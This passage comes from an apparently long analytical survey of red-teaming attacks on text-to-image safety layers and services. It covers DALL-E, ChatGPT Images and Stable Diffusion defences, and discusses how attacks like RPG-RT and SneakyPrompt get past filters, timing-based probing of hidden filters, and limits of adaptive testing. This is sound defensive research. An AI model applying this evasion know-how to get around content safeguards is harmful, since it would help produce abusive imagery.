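RPG-RT's result also gives some support to the conflict explanation. It succeeded on 63.19% of images against the text classifier alone. If the classifier acted independently of the other layers, adding it should have left RPG-RT with at least 63.19% of its 34.17% success rate, or about 21.6%, but the rate fell to 13.89%. SneakyPrompt, which had the next-highest score against the classifier alone, also fell further than expected, to 4.78% rather than at least 6.3%. Getting past the classifier was evidently harder when the same prompts also had to beat SLD-strong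 and the image filter, although SneakyPrompt's shortfall is only about 14 images if the total was 900.

The *T2I-RiskyPrompt* benchmark allows a similar calculation for filters alone, using the same 700 starting prompts throughout. MJA's success rates against the four individual filters were 41%, 52%, 79% and 54%, which multiply to about 9%. Correcting for the generator raises the estimate to at most 18%, but MJA's actual rate against all four together was 25%. MMA-Diffusion's individual rates multiply to 6.5%, and its actual rate against all four was 5%. The same filters' failures can therefore appear correlated under one attack but not another. These estimates are rougher than the earlier ones because the benchmark counts prompts rather than images.

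### Searching against every layer at once

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transstratal Adversarial Attack*, make the opposing case. They agree that earlier attacks are largely ineffective against combined layers, but argue that this is because developers designed those attacks to beat individual defences. In their view, prompt filters, removal methods and image filters have overlapping weaknesses that an attacker can exploit to get through the whole system. Their black-box attack searches for a prompt that does this by testing each candidate against all the layers at once.

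They tested it on 14 image models, including versions of Stable Diffusion, DALL-E and Midjourney, and on 17 safety modules. The average success rate was 85.6%, which they report is 73.5% better than the leading earlier methods. If the 73.5% is in percentage points, the earlier methods averaged about 12%, similar to the success rates of the six earlier attacks against the filter and SLD-strong. If it is a relative improvement, they averaged about 49%, so the layered systems were already weak before the new attack.

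The 85.6% average success rate is hard to reconcile with the claim that layering makes image generators safe in general. RPG-RT also trained against a full combination, yet succeeded on only 13.89% of images. These figures come from different tests, so they don't show how much better the newer attack is. Some combinations could also have blocked most attempts despite the 85.6% average. For example, an attack that succeeded 98% of the time on eleven models and 40% on the other three would have the same average.

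A high success rate also doesn't establish that layers share weaknesses, because a long enough search can get past independent ones. Suppose three layers fail independently, and each lets through one candidate prompt in ten. One candidate in a thousand gets past all three. An attacker who tries $M$ candidates at random finds at least one that works with probability

$$1-(1-0.001)^M$$

which reaches 85.6% after about 1,900 tries. A search that learns from its failures should need fewer. RPG-RT made 9,000 queries in training, so the number isn't outlandish.

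Layering can therefore fail because prompts that beat one layer are unusually likely to beat the others, as Xie and colleagues propose, or because prompts that beat every layer are rare but can still be found. Limiting the number of attempts would help a defender a good deal if working prompts are rare, but much less if the layers share a weakness that an attacker can find by testing a copy of one layer.

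Prompts are evidence that two layers share a weakness only if the attacker didn't test them against the second layer while writing them. *MacPrompt* provides good evidence of this kind for forbidden objects, because its attack trained against a filter and then also beat removal methods. Cao and colleagues' transfer test gave more mixed results. More of their attackers' success carried over from the filter to SLD-strong than the other way, so how much the weaknesses overlap apparently depends on which layer the attacker starts from.

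### Why layers fail together

The simplest reason an attack gets past several layers is that they all miss the same content. Stable Diffusion's built-in filter checks only for sexual concepts and lets most bloody pictures through. Adding it after a removal method that erases nudity gives the system two defences against sexual images but almost none against gore. Cao and colleagues tested their combinations only on nudity, which the built-in filter was made to catch. For violence, the filter would add very little to SLD-strong.

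This may also explain why MJA did better than expected in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, where the image classifier stops few prompts about weapons and conflict. If another filter is also weak on weapons, both will tend to fail on the same prompts, and the share of prompts that pass both filters will exceed the product of their average pass rates.

Layers can also share a component. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP to encode the prompt, its built-in filter uses CLIP to classify the image, and one of the image classifiers in Cao and colleagues' test takes CLIP vectors as input. Two image filters that rely on CLIP might both miss an image that CLIP represents badly. Using different models would make a shared error less likely, though models trained on similar data can still make similar mistakes.

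Sharing an encoder may also help the defender, since a prompt filter that uses the generator's own encoding, as GuardT2I does, may be harder to get around. It therefore makes more sense for a prompt filter to share an encoder with the generator than with another filter.

One layer may also change which pictures reach the next one. Dividing P4D-K's success against SLD-strong and the built-in filter together (14.11) by its success against SLD-strong alone (29.93) suggests that the filter accepted about 47% of the unsafe pictures that SLD-strong let through. Without SLD-strong, the filter accepted at most 22% of P4D-K's unsafe pictures. For SneakyPrompt, the corresponding figures are 71% with SLD-strong and at most 29% without it.

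SLD-strong may have toned the nudity down without removing it. NudeNet would still flag such a picture, but the built-in filter might accept it, because the filter rejects a picture only when its similarity to a stored concept is high enough. SLD-strong would then make some unsafe pictures harder for the filter to catch. The results for Ring-A-Bell fit this idea, because that attack strengthens the unsafe content. The filter accepted only about 3% of the unsafe pictures that Ring-A-Bell produced from SLD-strong, no more than it might have accepted without SLD.

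The change in prompts could produce the same pattern, so this explanation is only a guess. Cao and colleagues could check it without new attacks by running the built-in filter on the pictures they made with SLD-strong alone. If the filter accepts about half of P4D-K's unsafe pictures, the explanation is probably right.

### A defence added from outside

An operator can also add a layer without changing the existing ones. *DiSCO* (Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that needs no access to the model's weights. If a safety check flags the first picture, DiSCO adds words to the end of the prompt and the system draws again. A language model suggests the words, and DiSCO keeps those whose trial pictures look most like 25 safe examples from the same system and least like 25 unsafe ones, as measured with CLIP.

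DiSCO was tested on prompts published with four earlier attacks. The table shows the percentage of prompts that produced nudity on four defended versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, for the two attacks on which the defences differ most clearly. SAFREE, like SLD, intervenes while the image is being generated, whereas RECE and ESD change the model's weights.

| Defence | Ring-A-Bell | Ring-A-Bell with DiSCO | MMA-Diffusion | MMA-Diffusion with DiSCO |
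|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD-max | 72.6 | 48.4 | 52.5 | 27.7 |
| SAFREE | 52.6 | 27.0 | 33.6 | 11.5 |
| RECE | 3.2 | 0.4 | 32.0 | 10.0 |
| ESD | 23.2 | 13.0 | 6.2 | 1.0 |

DiSCO lowered the success rate in all sixteen combinations of attack and defence. The average reduction was 52.5% on defended systems and 37.3% on undefended ones. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that DiSCO complements existing defences. The defence has already moved most pictures towards safety, so DiSCO has less left to correct, and its unsafe examples are ones that the defended system still produces.

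They also argue that these remaining failures have a common cause, which is that no safeguard fully removes the model's ability to produce the unsafe content. This is close to the hidden-concept explanation. But a common cause doesn't make defences fail on the same prompts. RECE and ESD started from the same model, yet RECE stopped nearly all of Ring-A-Bell's prompts and missed almost a third of MMA-Diffusion's, while ESD did better against MMA-Diffusion than against Ring-A-Bell.

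DiSCO's measured benefit needs careful reading because the test uses NudeNet twice, first to select the pictures DiSCO should redo and then to check whether the new ones are safe. An operator who ran NudeNet and withheld every flagged picture would score 0% by this measure, which is better than DiSCO. DiSCO's advantage is that it provides a picture instead of a refusal. It can't correct a picture that NudeNet wrongly passes, so it isn't a layer of security independent of NudeNet.

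Redrawing only the flagged pictures also lowers the success rate by itself. If every prompt has a 50% chance of producing nudity, the detector flags half the pictures. When the system redraws those from the unchanged prompts, half of them come out safe, so the success rate falls from 50% to 25%. A starting rate of 10% would fall to 1%, a much larger relative reduction. Better-defended systems start from lower rates, so some of DiSCO's apparent advantage on them could come from this effect.

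Real prompts vary, and some produce nudity nearly every time, so redrawing won't help as much as in the example. Zhang and colleagues tested 340 prompts whose first picture on undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4 was unsafe. After they added random words, 73.2% of the new pictures were still unsafe, compared with 63.1% when DiSCO chose the words. Random words therefore gave nearly three-quarters of the improvement, and DiSCO's search added about 10 percentage points. They didn't repeat this comparison on defended systems, where it would show whether DiSCO works better on top of another defence.

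The search is also slow. It draws 180 quick trial pictures for each flagged prompt and took 72 to 140 seconds on the hardware used for most of the systems, while an ordinary picture from Stable Diffusion 1.4 took less than 3 seconds. The added words sometimes introduce an unrelated subject, such as a Minion, that dominates the picture.

A test against APT, an attack that uses a language model to extend prompts, gives better evidence that the added words do more than keep NudeNet from flagging pictures. On the version of Stable Diffusion protected by RECE, a different detector, Q16, flagged 15.6% of the pictures from APT's prompts, and DiSCO reduced this to 0.2%. NudeNet had flagged only 2.7% of them, so the drop is too large to have come from redrawing those alone, and DiSCO must have changed many pictures that NudeNet had not flagged. The evidence of independent protection would be stronger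 if Q16 played no part in choosing which prompts to change.

Zhang and colleagues present APT as a direct competitor to DiSCO, since both add words to a prompt. But they applied DiSCO to prompts that APT had already produced, so APT could not look for prompts that would stay unsafe after DiSCO extended them, or for pictures that the triggering detector would miss.

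## What is known about hosted services and how attacks fare on them

Researchers who attack Stable Diffusion can choose its defences and switch them off one at a time, but on a hosted service only the operator can do this. Outsiders see images and refusals, and have to work out the rest from the operator's documents or the service's behaviour. A surprising success rate could come from the service's filters, its image model, its rules on which images it allows, or a change the operator made shortly before the test.

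### OpenAI's account of its defences

DALL-E 3, an earlier OpenAI image model, put a language model between the user and the image generator. The language model expanded a short prompt into a detailed description and could also refuse the request (Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, *Exposing the Guardrails*, 2025). DALL-E 3 is a diffusion model, like Stable Diffusion, but 4o image generation, which OpenAI introduced in March 2025, is autoregressive. It builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. An attack like P4D, which tries to match a diffusion model's noise estimates, would have no obvious target in 4o image generation even if OpenAI published the weights.

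OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the defences in the order they apply to a request. First, the chat model can refuse to call the image tool. If it does call the tool, classifiers check the prompt and any uploaded images, and can block the request. After the image is generated, other classifiers check it for child sexual abuse material. A "reasoning monitor", a model trained to apply OpenAI's content rules to text and images, can also withhold anything else that breaks those rules.

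OpenAI tested this system with and without the chat model's refusals, on three sets of prompts. Outside testers produced one set while trying to get round the defences, a program wrote another, and the third was meant to resemble everyday use. The table gives unsafe results and wrongful refusals (refusals of requests that the rules allow) as percentages.

| Test set | Chat model can refuse | Unsafe results | Wrongful refusals |
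|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | No | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| Outside testers | Yes | 2.9 | 14.4 |
| Machine-written | No | 3.1 | 10.1 |
| Machine-written | Yes | 2.5 | 17.0 |
| Everyday use | No | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Everyday use | Yes | 6.8 | 0.7 |

On the outside testers' prompts, letting the chat model refuse requests cut unsafe results by about a third but more than doubled wrongful refusals. For their violent, abusive or hateful requests, unsafe results fell from 8.6% to 4.8% and wrongful refusals rose from 8.3% to 20.5%. Each pair of tests used the same image model and rules, so the differences come from this one safeguard. An operator that left it out to avoid annoying customers would have a less safe service than an otherwise identical one that kept it.

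Oddly, unsafe results were most common on the everyday prompts, and OpenAI doesn't explain why. Perhaps many of the testers' requests plainly broke the rules, which made them easier to catch than borderline ones.

By April 2026 the service could also reason about a prompt before generating an image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) compares this "thinking" mode with the "instant" mode. In both modes, classifiers check the request first, and a safety reasoning model then checks every input to the image model and the image it produces.

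In the test, OpenAI measured each layer separately, which no outsider could do. It wrote prompts meant to break its rules, let the model generate the images, and had an automated grader judge each image ten times. It then worked out which of the unsafe images each layer would have stopped. Thinking mode produced so few unsafe images on the first run that OpenAI ran the prompts again to get enough.

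| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures drawn | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Unsafe pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Unsafe pictures caught by the image layer | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Unsafe pictures caught by the prompt layer | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Unsafe pictures missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Missed pictures as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

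OpenAI attributes thinking mode's lower share of unsafe pictures to training that turns a harmful request into a safe one. But the two layers missed a larger share of the unsafe pictures that thinking mode still produced, so the final results for the two modes were almost the same. The training may prevent the most blatant pictures and leave borderline ones that are harder to catch. The layers don't seem to have missed many of the same kinds of pictures, since independent layers would together have missed about 20 pictures in instant mode and 56 in thinking mode.

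An attack could therefore succeed equally often in both modes but fail for different reasons. A failed attempt is more likely to produce a harmless picture in thinking mode, whereas the filters have to block more of the attempts in instant mode.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (8 September 2026) describes much the same layers. The main changes are that a language model now makes the first check and that the service examines an uploaded picture together with the prompt. OpenAI again tested with prompts designed to break its rules, and this time reported the results by subject. The table gives percentages for Sunburst, one of the release's two models.

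| Subject | Safe picture | Request blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.4 | 89.1 | 0.52 |
| Violence and gore | 83.1 | 16.3 | 0.64 |
| Hate | 87.7 | 11.9 | 0.36 |
| Political content | 90.4 | 9.2 | 0.35 |
| Self-harm | 76.6 | 22.3 | 1.13 |
| Abuse | 72.9 | 25.4 | 1.69 |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9 | 10.2 | 2.86 |
| All subjects | 77.0 | 21.9 | 1.09 |

Almost all the protection against sexual content comes from blocking. For violence, five in six prompts produced a picture that OpenAI considers safe. An attack study limited to nudity, like most of Cao and colleagues' work, would therefore mainly test this service's filters. For violence, an attacker who got past the filters would still have to make the image model draw something that breaks the rules.

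Some of these rates are based on very few pictures. The figures for sexual content are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, in which case 0.52% would be a single picture.

### DALL-E's filters seen from outside

OpenAI's documents describe the purpose of each layer but include little about how it determines what to block. Villa and colleagues tried to learn more about DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 using only what a customer can observe. They relied mainly on how long each refusal took, because a simple text check takes less time than generating an image and inspecting it.

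DALL-E 2 refused certain words within a quarter of a second. It also refused altered versions of those words, but more slowly and with less consistent timing. Villa and colleagues infer that a word list acts first, followed by a slower check that may compare the encoded prompt with forbidden concepts.

Refusals took at least 1.07 seconds on DALL-E 3, compared with 0.14 seconds on DALL-E 2. Most DALL-E 3 refusals arrived within five seconds, and a smaller group after about 12.5 seconds, slightly later than most finished pictures. This suggests that the language model rewrites or refuses the prompt near the start and that an image filter acts at the end.

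Evidence for this account came from a flaw in the ChatGPT website. The site sent the rewritten prompt to the user's browser without displaying it, so Villa and colleagues could see when rewriting finished and image generation began. Error messages fell into early and late groups, as they would if some filters acted before image generation and others after it. The researchers reported the flaw to OpenAI, which acknowledged it. The order of the stages is fairly well supported, but the proposed workings of each filter rest partly on earlier research and OpenAI's descriptions.

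Their comparison of the two models comes closest to a direct transfer test. They sent 84 adversarial prompts to both services:

| | DALL-E 2 accepted | DALL-E 2 refused |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 accepted | 47 | 8 |
| DALL-E 3 refused | 11 | 18 |

DALL-E 3 accepted 8 of the 26 prompts that DALL-E 2 refused, so it was not simply stricter. The two services come from the same company, yet they disagreed on about a fifth of the 84 prompts. Villa and colleagues also took 100 of the most toxic rewritten prompts that DALL-E 3 had turned into pictures and sent them to DALL-E 2, which refused 23. These are acceptance rates, so they don't measure how many of the pictures were unsafe.

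The researchers also checked whether DALL-E 3 was using OpenAI's public moderation service, which scores text for harm. It apparently wasn't, because DALL-E 3 accepted 19 prompts that the moderation service flagged. DALL-E 3 also refused 1,652 of 3,402 prompts, and the moderation service had flagged only 344 of those. An attacker who used the service as a stand-in for DALL-E 3's hidden filters would have badly underestimated how much those filters block. However, most of the prompts were translations into languages other than English, and the moderation service may be weaker in those.

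DALL-E 3's rewriting adds a step that most tests on Stable Diffusion leave out. If $R(x)$ is the rewritten version of prompt $x$, the generator draws

$$G(R(x),s)\quad\text{rather than}\quad G(x,s)$$

An attacker may tune $x$ word by word to affect a generator, but the generator receives a rewritten prompt instead. The attack works only if the rewritten prompt keeps the unsafe meaning, which the rewriting model tends to soften. For the 33 English prompts that DALL-E 3 accepted, rewriting lowered the moderation service's toxicity score by 64% on average, and by 84% at the median. Rewriting can also vary between runs, which may be why DALL-E 3 sometimes refused a prompt and later accepted it.

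The rewriting step protected unevenly across languages, and prompts in one language led to more than 2.3 times as many harmful pictures as prompts in English. Villa and colleagues also found that the language model and the image model could interpret the same phrase differently, so a rewritten prompt could follow the language model's instructions and still produce a forbidden subject. Li and colleagues' filter-generator discrepancy therefore seems to have existed in a commercial service, with the rewriting model in the filter's place.

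The name "DALL-E 3" covered more than one system. Villa and colleagues got the language model to output its instructions, and found small differences between the version in ChatGPT and the version for developers. Text extracted this way can be incomplete or invented, though they checked it by repeating the requests and comparing the answers. Two research groups testing DALL-E 3 in the same week could therefore have faced slightly different safeguards.

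### Attacks on commercial services

Cao and colleagues ran four of their attacks on DALL-E 3, using ten prompts for nudity. The table compares the results with those against their three-layer combination on Stable Diffusion 1.4. All figures are percentages of images.

| Attack | DALL-E 3 | Three layers on Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 4.67 | 4.78 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.67 | 0.00 |
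| FLIRT | 0.00 | 5.67 |
| RPG-RT | 31.33 | 13.89 |

SneakyPrompt and Ring-A-Bell did about equally badly on both systems. Ring-A-Bell worked well when SLD-strong was the only defence but was nearly useless on DALL-E 3, as one would expect from a service with several layers, at least one of which checks text.

DALL-E 3's prompt rewriting may also have hurt Ring-A-Bell in particular. Ring-A-Bell's prompts are strange strings that depend on their exact effect on a CLIP encoder, which a language model is unlikely to preserve when it rewrites them. RPG-RT's prompts had the lowest perplexity of any attack in the main nudity test, so they read more like ordinary text and probably survive rewriting better. But RPG-RT also trained on DALL-E 3's own responses, so it is hard to attribute its lead to wording alone.

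With 30 images for each prompt, these percentages correspond to 14, 2, 0 and 94 successes out of 300. A single prompt that always worked would add ten percentage points, so RPG-RT's higher score on DALL-E 3 than on the open system is weak evidence that DALL-E 3 was easier to attack.

SneakyPrompt succeeded on 22.67% of images from Leonardo.ai, 11.67% from a hosted version of Stable Diffusion XL and 4.67% from DALL-E 3. RPG-RT did at least twice as well as any other attack on all three services. Cao and colleagues again give no results for the unmodified prompts. SneakyPrompt's higher rate on Leonardo.ai might be due to weaker filters, an image model that produced nudity more readily, or a policy that allowed more nudity.

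Villa and colleagues cite a much higher success rate, 57.15%, for SneakyPrompt against DALL-E 2's filters, taken from the attack's original study. The fall from 57.15% to 4.67% doesn't reliably measure the improvement between DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, because the two tests used different prompts. If the older figure counts prompts that got past the filters rather than unsafe pictures, the comparison also overstates the fall. The defences had changed too, from a word list to a language model that rewrites prompts.

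In *Universally Unfiltered and Unseen*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested an attack called U3-Attack on DALL-E 3, Leonardo.ai and two Runway systems. One of the Runway systems does inpainting, in which the model redraws part of a picture the user uploads. There the attacker can alter the picture to mislead the image filter and change the prompt to get past the prompt filter. Yan and colleagues report about four times the success rate of MMA-Diffusion, which can also alter both the picture and the prompt.

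The attacker's access matters more here than the fourfold improvement, which could mean a rise from 5% to 20% or from 20% to 80%. Part of an uploaded picture survives inpainting unchanged, so the attacker directly controls some of what the image filter checks, which someone who can only type a prompt does not. Success rates for inpainting and ordinary prompts therefore shouldn't be compared as if they measured the same weakness, even when both come from one company's service.

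The attack is also partly a transfer attack, because Yan and colleagues developed the picture alteration against Stable Diffusion's public image filter. They did not use the image model's gradients. If the alteration worked on Runway for the reason they give, Runway's image filter must have shared some weakness with the public one.

Operators can also act against the person sending the prompts. For biological misuse, OpenAI combines automated review with human reviewers and sometimes suspends accounts that show a pattern of abuse. Villa and colleagues suggest that a service could detect attacks such as SneakyPrompt because they involve many similar requests, some refused and some accepted. A success rate measured on an unmonitored account could be higher than a real attacker would achieve.

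### What each operator allows

Researchers usually use their own detector to decide whether a picture is unsafe, but a service is meant to block only what its operator forbids. If the detector flags a picture that the operator allows, researchers can count the attack as successful even though the service worked as intended.

For the DALL-E models, OpenAI used technical measures intended to block all pictures of public figures. When it launched 4o image generation, it began to allow pictures of adult public figures, unless the picture broke another rule or the person had opted out. It gave educational, historical, satirical and political speech as reasons for the change.

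Cao and colleagues tested for politicians with a classifier that recognises celebrities. On DALL-E 3, a recognisable politician would have meant that the safeguards had failed. 4o image generation would usually allow the same picture and might well produce it from a plain request. An attack written for DALL-E 3 would therefore appear to transfer very well to 4o image generation, even though no defence had failed.

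OpenAI loosened its rules on violence as well. It generally allows violence in artistic or fictional settings, and tries to prevent graphic, photorealistic violence in certain contexts. It also allows hateful symbols in critical, educational or neutral settings. A detector that checks only the picture can't apply these rules reliably, because a picture often doesn't show why someone asked for it. Q16, which Cao and colleagues used to judge violence, would probably flag some pictures that OpenAI allows.

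In OpenAI's own September 2026 test, 83.1% of prompts about violence led to a "safe" picture, meaning one that didn't break OpenAI's rules. A stricter judge could report a much lower figure for the same pictures.

OpenAI added a refusal for requests to imitate living artists, but not dead ones. Van Gogh's style, the standard test for removal methods, therefore wouldn't trigger that refusal. An edited version of Stable Diffusion fails its test if it draws a convincing Van Gogh, but OpenAI allows its own service to draw one.

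Rules can differ within one service, depending on the user and the type of request. OpenAI applies stricter limits to people it believes are under 18, with extra protection against self-harm and extremist content. At launch, 4o image generation could draw a photorealistic child from a text prompt but would not edit an uploaded photograph of a child. Test results therefore depend on the account and on how the tester submits the request, as well as on the service.

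Sending the plain request before the attack version helps a little in judging whether the safety measures failed. If the service readily generates an image from the plain request, its operator either allows the subject or fails to block it, and only the written rules show which. If the service refuses the plain request but generates an image from the attack version, a failure is much more likely, though the attack may have changed the request into something permitted.

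### Softening a request or blocking it

Services also differ in how they handle requests they won't fulfil. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (January 2026) tested Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5, along with five models that don't specialise in images. On the T2ISafety benchmark, 52% of Nano Banana Pro's results were safe, compared with 40% of Seedream 4.5's. Both did badly on violent and disturbing content.

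According to *A Safety Report*, Nano Banana Pro tends to soften harmful requests, while Seedream 4.5 tends to either block them or let them through. Images from prompts that get past Seedream's filters are often highly toxic or disturbing. Nano Banana Pro's approach resembles DALL-E 3's rewriting and the training behind OpenAI's thinking mode.

That difference could make attacks transfer unevenly even if the services are equally strict. An attack designed to get past filters should do well against a service that either blocks a request or leaks, because the filters are the main obstacle. If a service softens requests instead, a prompt can avoid every refusal and still produce a harmless picture. A bypass rate would therefore overstate an attack's success much more on Nano Banana Pro than on Seedream. This prediction is based on how the services behave on a benchmark, and testing it would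 require running the same attacks on both.

The 12-point gap between the services doesn't show which part of either system is responsible. Google's image model may be less likely to draw violence, its filters may be better, or its rules may happen to match the benchmark more closely. OpenAI's figures separate these causes better because thinking mode changed what the model drew for the same prompts, while letting the chat model refuse changed only a safeguard.

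Comparing the 40% and 52% with OpenAI's results also doesn't show that OpenAI's service is many times safer. OpenAI showed an unsafe picture for about 1% of its test prompts, but it wrote those prompts and judged the pictures by its own rules, while T2ISafety uses different prompts and a different standard.

### Services that change between tests

A published attack on a hosted service can be out of date by the time anyone reads it. Cao and colleagues' results are for DALL-E 3, and OpenAI has made at least five image-generation releases since that model. 4o image generation was followed by GPT-image-1.5 on 16 December 2025, according to OpenAI's *Uus ChatGPT Images on kohal* (2025), the Estonian version of the announcement. Images 2.0 came out in April 2026, Images 2.5 in September and, according to ETV Bharat's *ChatGPT Can Now Create Animated GIFs And Retain Reference Images* (2026), Images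 2.6 on 4 November.

Each release can change what the safeguards must handle. Images 2.6 makes animations and can keep reference pictures for later requests. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for it. A filter that was adequate for single pictures might miss something in a sequence of frames, so a low attack success rate against Images 2.5 wouldn't guarantee a low one against Images 2.6.

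The best evidence on what an update does comes from the September 2026 card, because OpenAI ran the same prompts on the old and new models. Images 2.0 showed an unsafe picture for 1.64% of them. The two new models did so for 1.09% and 1.41%, but neither difference was statistically significant. With Sunburst, safe pictures rose significantly, from 75.2% to 77.0%, and blocked requests fell significantly, from 23.1% to 21.9%. The update seems to have made the system rely slightly less on filters and slightly more on the image model to avoid unsafe pictures, with little change in the overall risk.

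Comparing rates from different system cards can be misleading. OpenAI's April figures for Images 2.0 implied that 0.87% of its pictures in instant mode were unsafe and missed by both layers. In September, the rate for Images 2.0 was 1.64%, nearly twice as high. The service may not have become less safe, because OpenAI could have used harder prompts or judged the pictures differently. Comparing April's 0.87% with the new models' 1.09% and 1.41% would suggest that Images 2.5 was less safe than Images 2.0, but the direct comparison found no sign of that.

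Safeguards can also change without a new model name. OpenAI says it has continuously retrained its safety reasoning model and revised the policies the model applies. Two tests of Images 2.0 run a few months apart may therefore have involved the same image model but different filters.

In June 2026, the British security company Mindgard got ChatGPT to produce violent and sexually explicit pictures by slightly changing a prompt that was already in wide use as a joke, according to a BBC report cited in TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026). Two months earlier, OpenAI had reported that 99.1% of its adversarial prompts led to a safe result. The two findings are compatible because an attacker needs only one working prompt, and a service can stop almost every prompt in a large test and still let a few through.

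OpenAI said it had added safeguards to block such requests. Mindgard's researchers said small changes to the prompts still produced disturbing pictures. Someone who retested only the original prompts could have concluded that OpenAI had fixed the problem.

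## Whether a failed transferred attack shows that a defence is strong

When an attack built for one defence fails against another, the second defence may be strong, or the attack may have been unsuited to it. What the failure shows depends on which of the three explanations applies. If prompts that beat removal methods tend to fail against filters, the next attacker will face the same difficulty. If a model has only hidden an unsafe concept, the attacker may just have tried the wrong way to reach it. If layers work because few prompts get past all of them, the number of prompts an attacker can try matters most.

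### The argument for adaptive testing

Researchers met this problem earlier with image classifiers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, found that tiny changes to a picture could make a network mislabel it, and that the same altered picture often fooled another network trained separately. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017) used this against a hosted service in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They trained a stand-in model on the service's answers and altered pictures to fool it. The service mislabelled 84.24% of those pictures.

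Many later defences seemed to stop attacks of this kind, then failed against attacks designed for them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Standard attacks use a network's gradients to direct their search for its mistakes. Seven of the defences made the gradients useless for this without correcting the mistakes, so standard attacks failed. Attacks adjusted for this broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

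An attack adapted to a defence can also fail to expose its weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defences whose developers had already tested them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen.

The logic behind this work is simple. Let $S(a,D)$ be the success rate of attack $a$ against defence $D$, and let $\mathcal A$ be the set of all possible attacks. Then

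$$S(a,D)\le\max_{a'\in\mathcal A}S(a',D)$$

A low score for one attack does not show that a defence is strong, because a different attack could still score high, which would show that the defence is weak.

### The argument from access and cost

An operator could reply that the best possible attack isn't the one its service faces. Attackers of a hosted service have no weights or gradients, they often pay for each picture, and the operator can close their accounts. The operator cares about the best attack that costs no more than some realistic budget $B$:

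$$V_D(B)=\max_{a:\ \text{cost}(a)\le B}S(a,D)$$

An attacker who can't send trial queries is limited to zero-query attacks, the kind that transfer tests measure. If attacks on a defence succeeded 1% of the time with no trial queries and 40% of the time after thousands, the defence would still stop most casual misuse.

Both arguments can be right because they concern different budgets, and the disagreement is over which budget is realistic. Attackers can run their own copy of an open model and query it as often as they like without being monitored, so a failed transfer is very weak evidence of safety. The cost argument is stronger for a hosted service, but only if each attacker has to pay separately. People can share a prompt that works, or a trained attack model such as RPG-RT, so one well-funded person could pay for an attack that many others use.

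### AdvUnlearn in three studies

Attacks on the same defence can have very different success rates. AdvUnlearn is the removal method that searches for adversarial prompts during training and learns to resist them. In Cao and colleagues' nudity test, six earlier attacks succeeded against it on 0.25% to 1.93% of images (the paper's text gives the highest of these as 2.04%, but its table gives 1.93%). RPG-RT, which was trained on feedback from the defended model, succeeded on 40.35%. Someone who had run only the six earlier attacks would have thought the defence nearly unbreakable.

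Two other groups attacked the same defence. Zhang and colleagues, who developed it, used several attacks that Cao's group did not, including UnlearnDiffAtk, a white-box prompt attack, and CCE, which learns a vector for the concept from pictures and so needs more access than a prompt box provides. Chin, Chen and colleagues (2024) used ICER, a black-box attack they describe in *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay*. ICER uses a language model to write readable prompts, learns from its earlier successes, and aims for an unsafe picture close to the one originally requested.

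The table gives success rates against AdvUnlearn for nudity. In Cao's second column, a prompt counts as a success if at least one of 30 images succeeds. Chin's group required one unsafe image out of three, and that image also had to resemble the original request.

| Attack | Zhang: prompts (%) | Cao: images (%) | Cao: prompts, 30 images (%) | Chin: prompts, 3 images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCE | 39.44 | – | – | – |
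| UnlearnDiffAtk | 21.13 | – | – | 4.08 |
| MMA-Diffusion | – | 0.95 | 24.21 | 0.86 |
| P4D (P4D-K in Cao) | – | 0.98 | 22.11 | 3.22 |
| SneakyPrompt | – | 0.74 | 16.84 | 2.15 |
| Ring-A-Bell | – | 0.25 | 6.32 | 2.11 |
| FLIRT | – | 1.93 | 47.37 | 6.22 |
| ICER | – | – | – | 17.60 |
| RPG-RT | – | 40.35 | 100.00 | – |

AdvUnlearn's developers had already found it more vulnerable than the six low scores suggest, since UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on about a fifth of their prompts. The same attack's success rate was only 4.08% in Chin's study, which used harder prompts because it excluded any that already produced nudity on one of its six defended models. It also did not count an attack as successful if the image strayed from the original scene.

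The six low scores also look different when counted by prompt. MMA-Diffusion's 0.95% is 27 images out of 2,850, but these came from 23 of the 95 prompts, and almost none of its prompts worked more than once in 30 tries. These scattered successes might be real but unreliable attacks, or they might include false alarms from the nudity detector, which would matter a good deal at rates this low. RPG-RT, by contrast, succeeded with every prompt and needed 2.71 tries on average to get its first unsafe image.

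Four of the six earlier attacks (both versions of P4D, SneakyPrompt and FLIRT) use the target during their search, and FLIRT uses more queries than RPG-RT, so the gap between 1.93% and 40.35% is not a gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. The AdvUnlearn case is more worrying than an ordinary failed transfer because even attacks run directly against the defended model made it look much stronger than it was.

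P4D probably failed because it searches for the same kind of prompt that AdvUnlearn trains against. Its low score therefore mainly shows that AdvUnlearn resists the kind of attack it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues chose UnlearnDiffAtk as their main test partly because it has a different objective.

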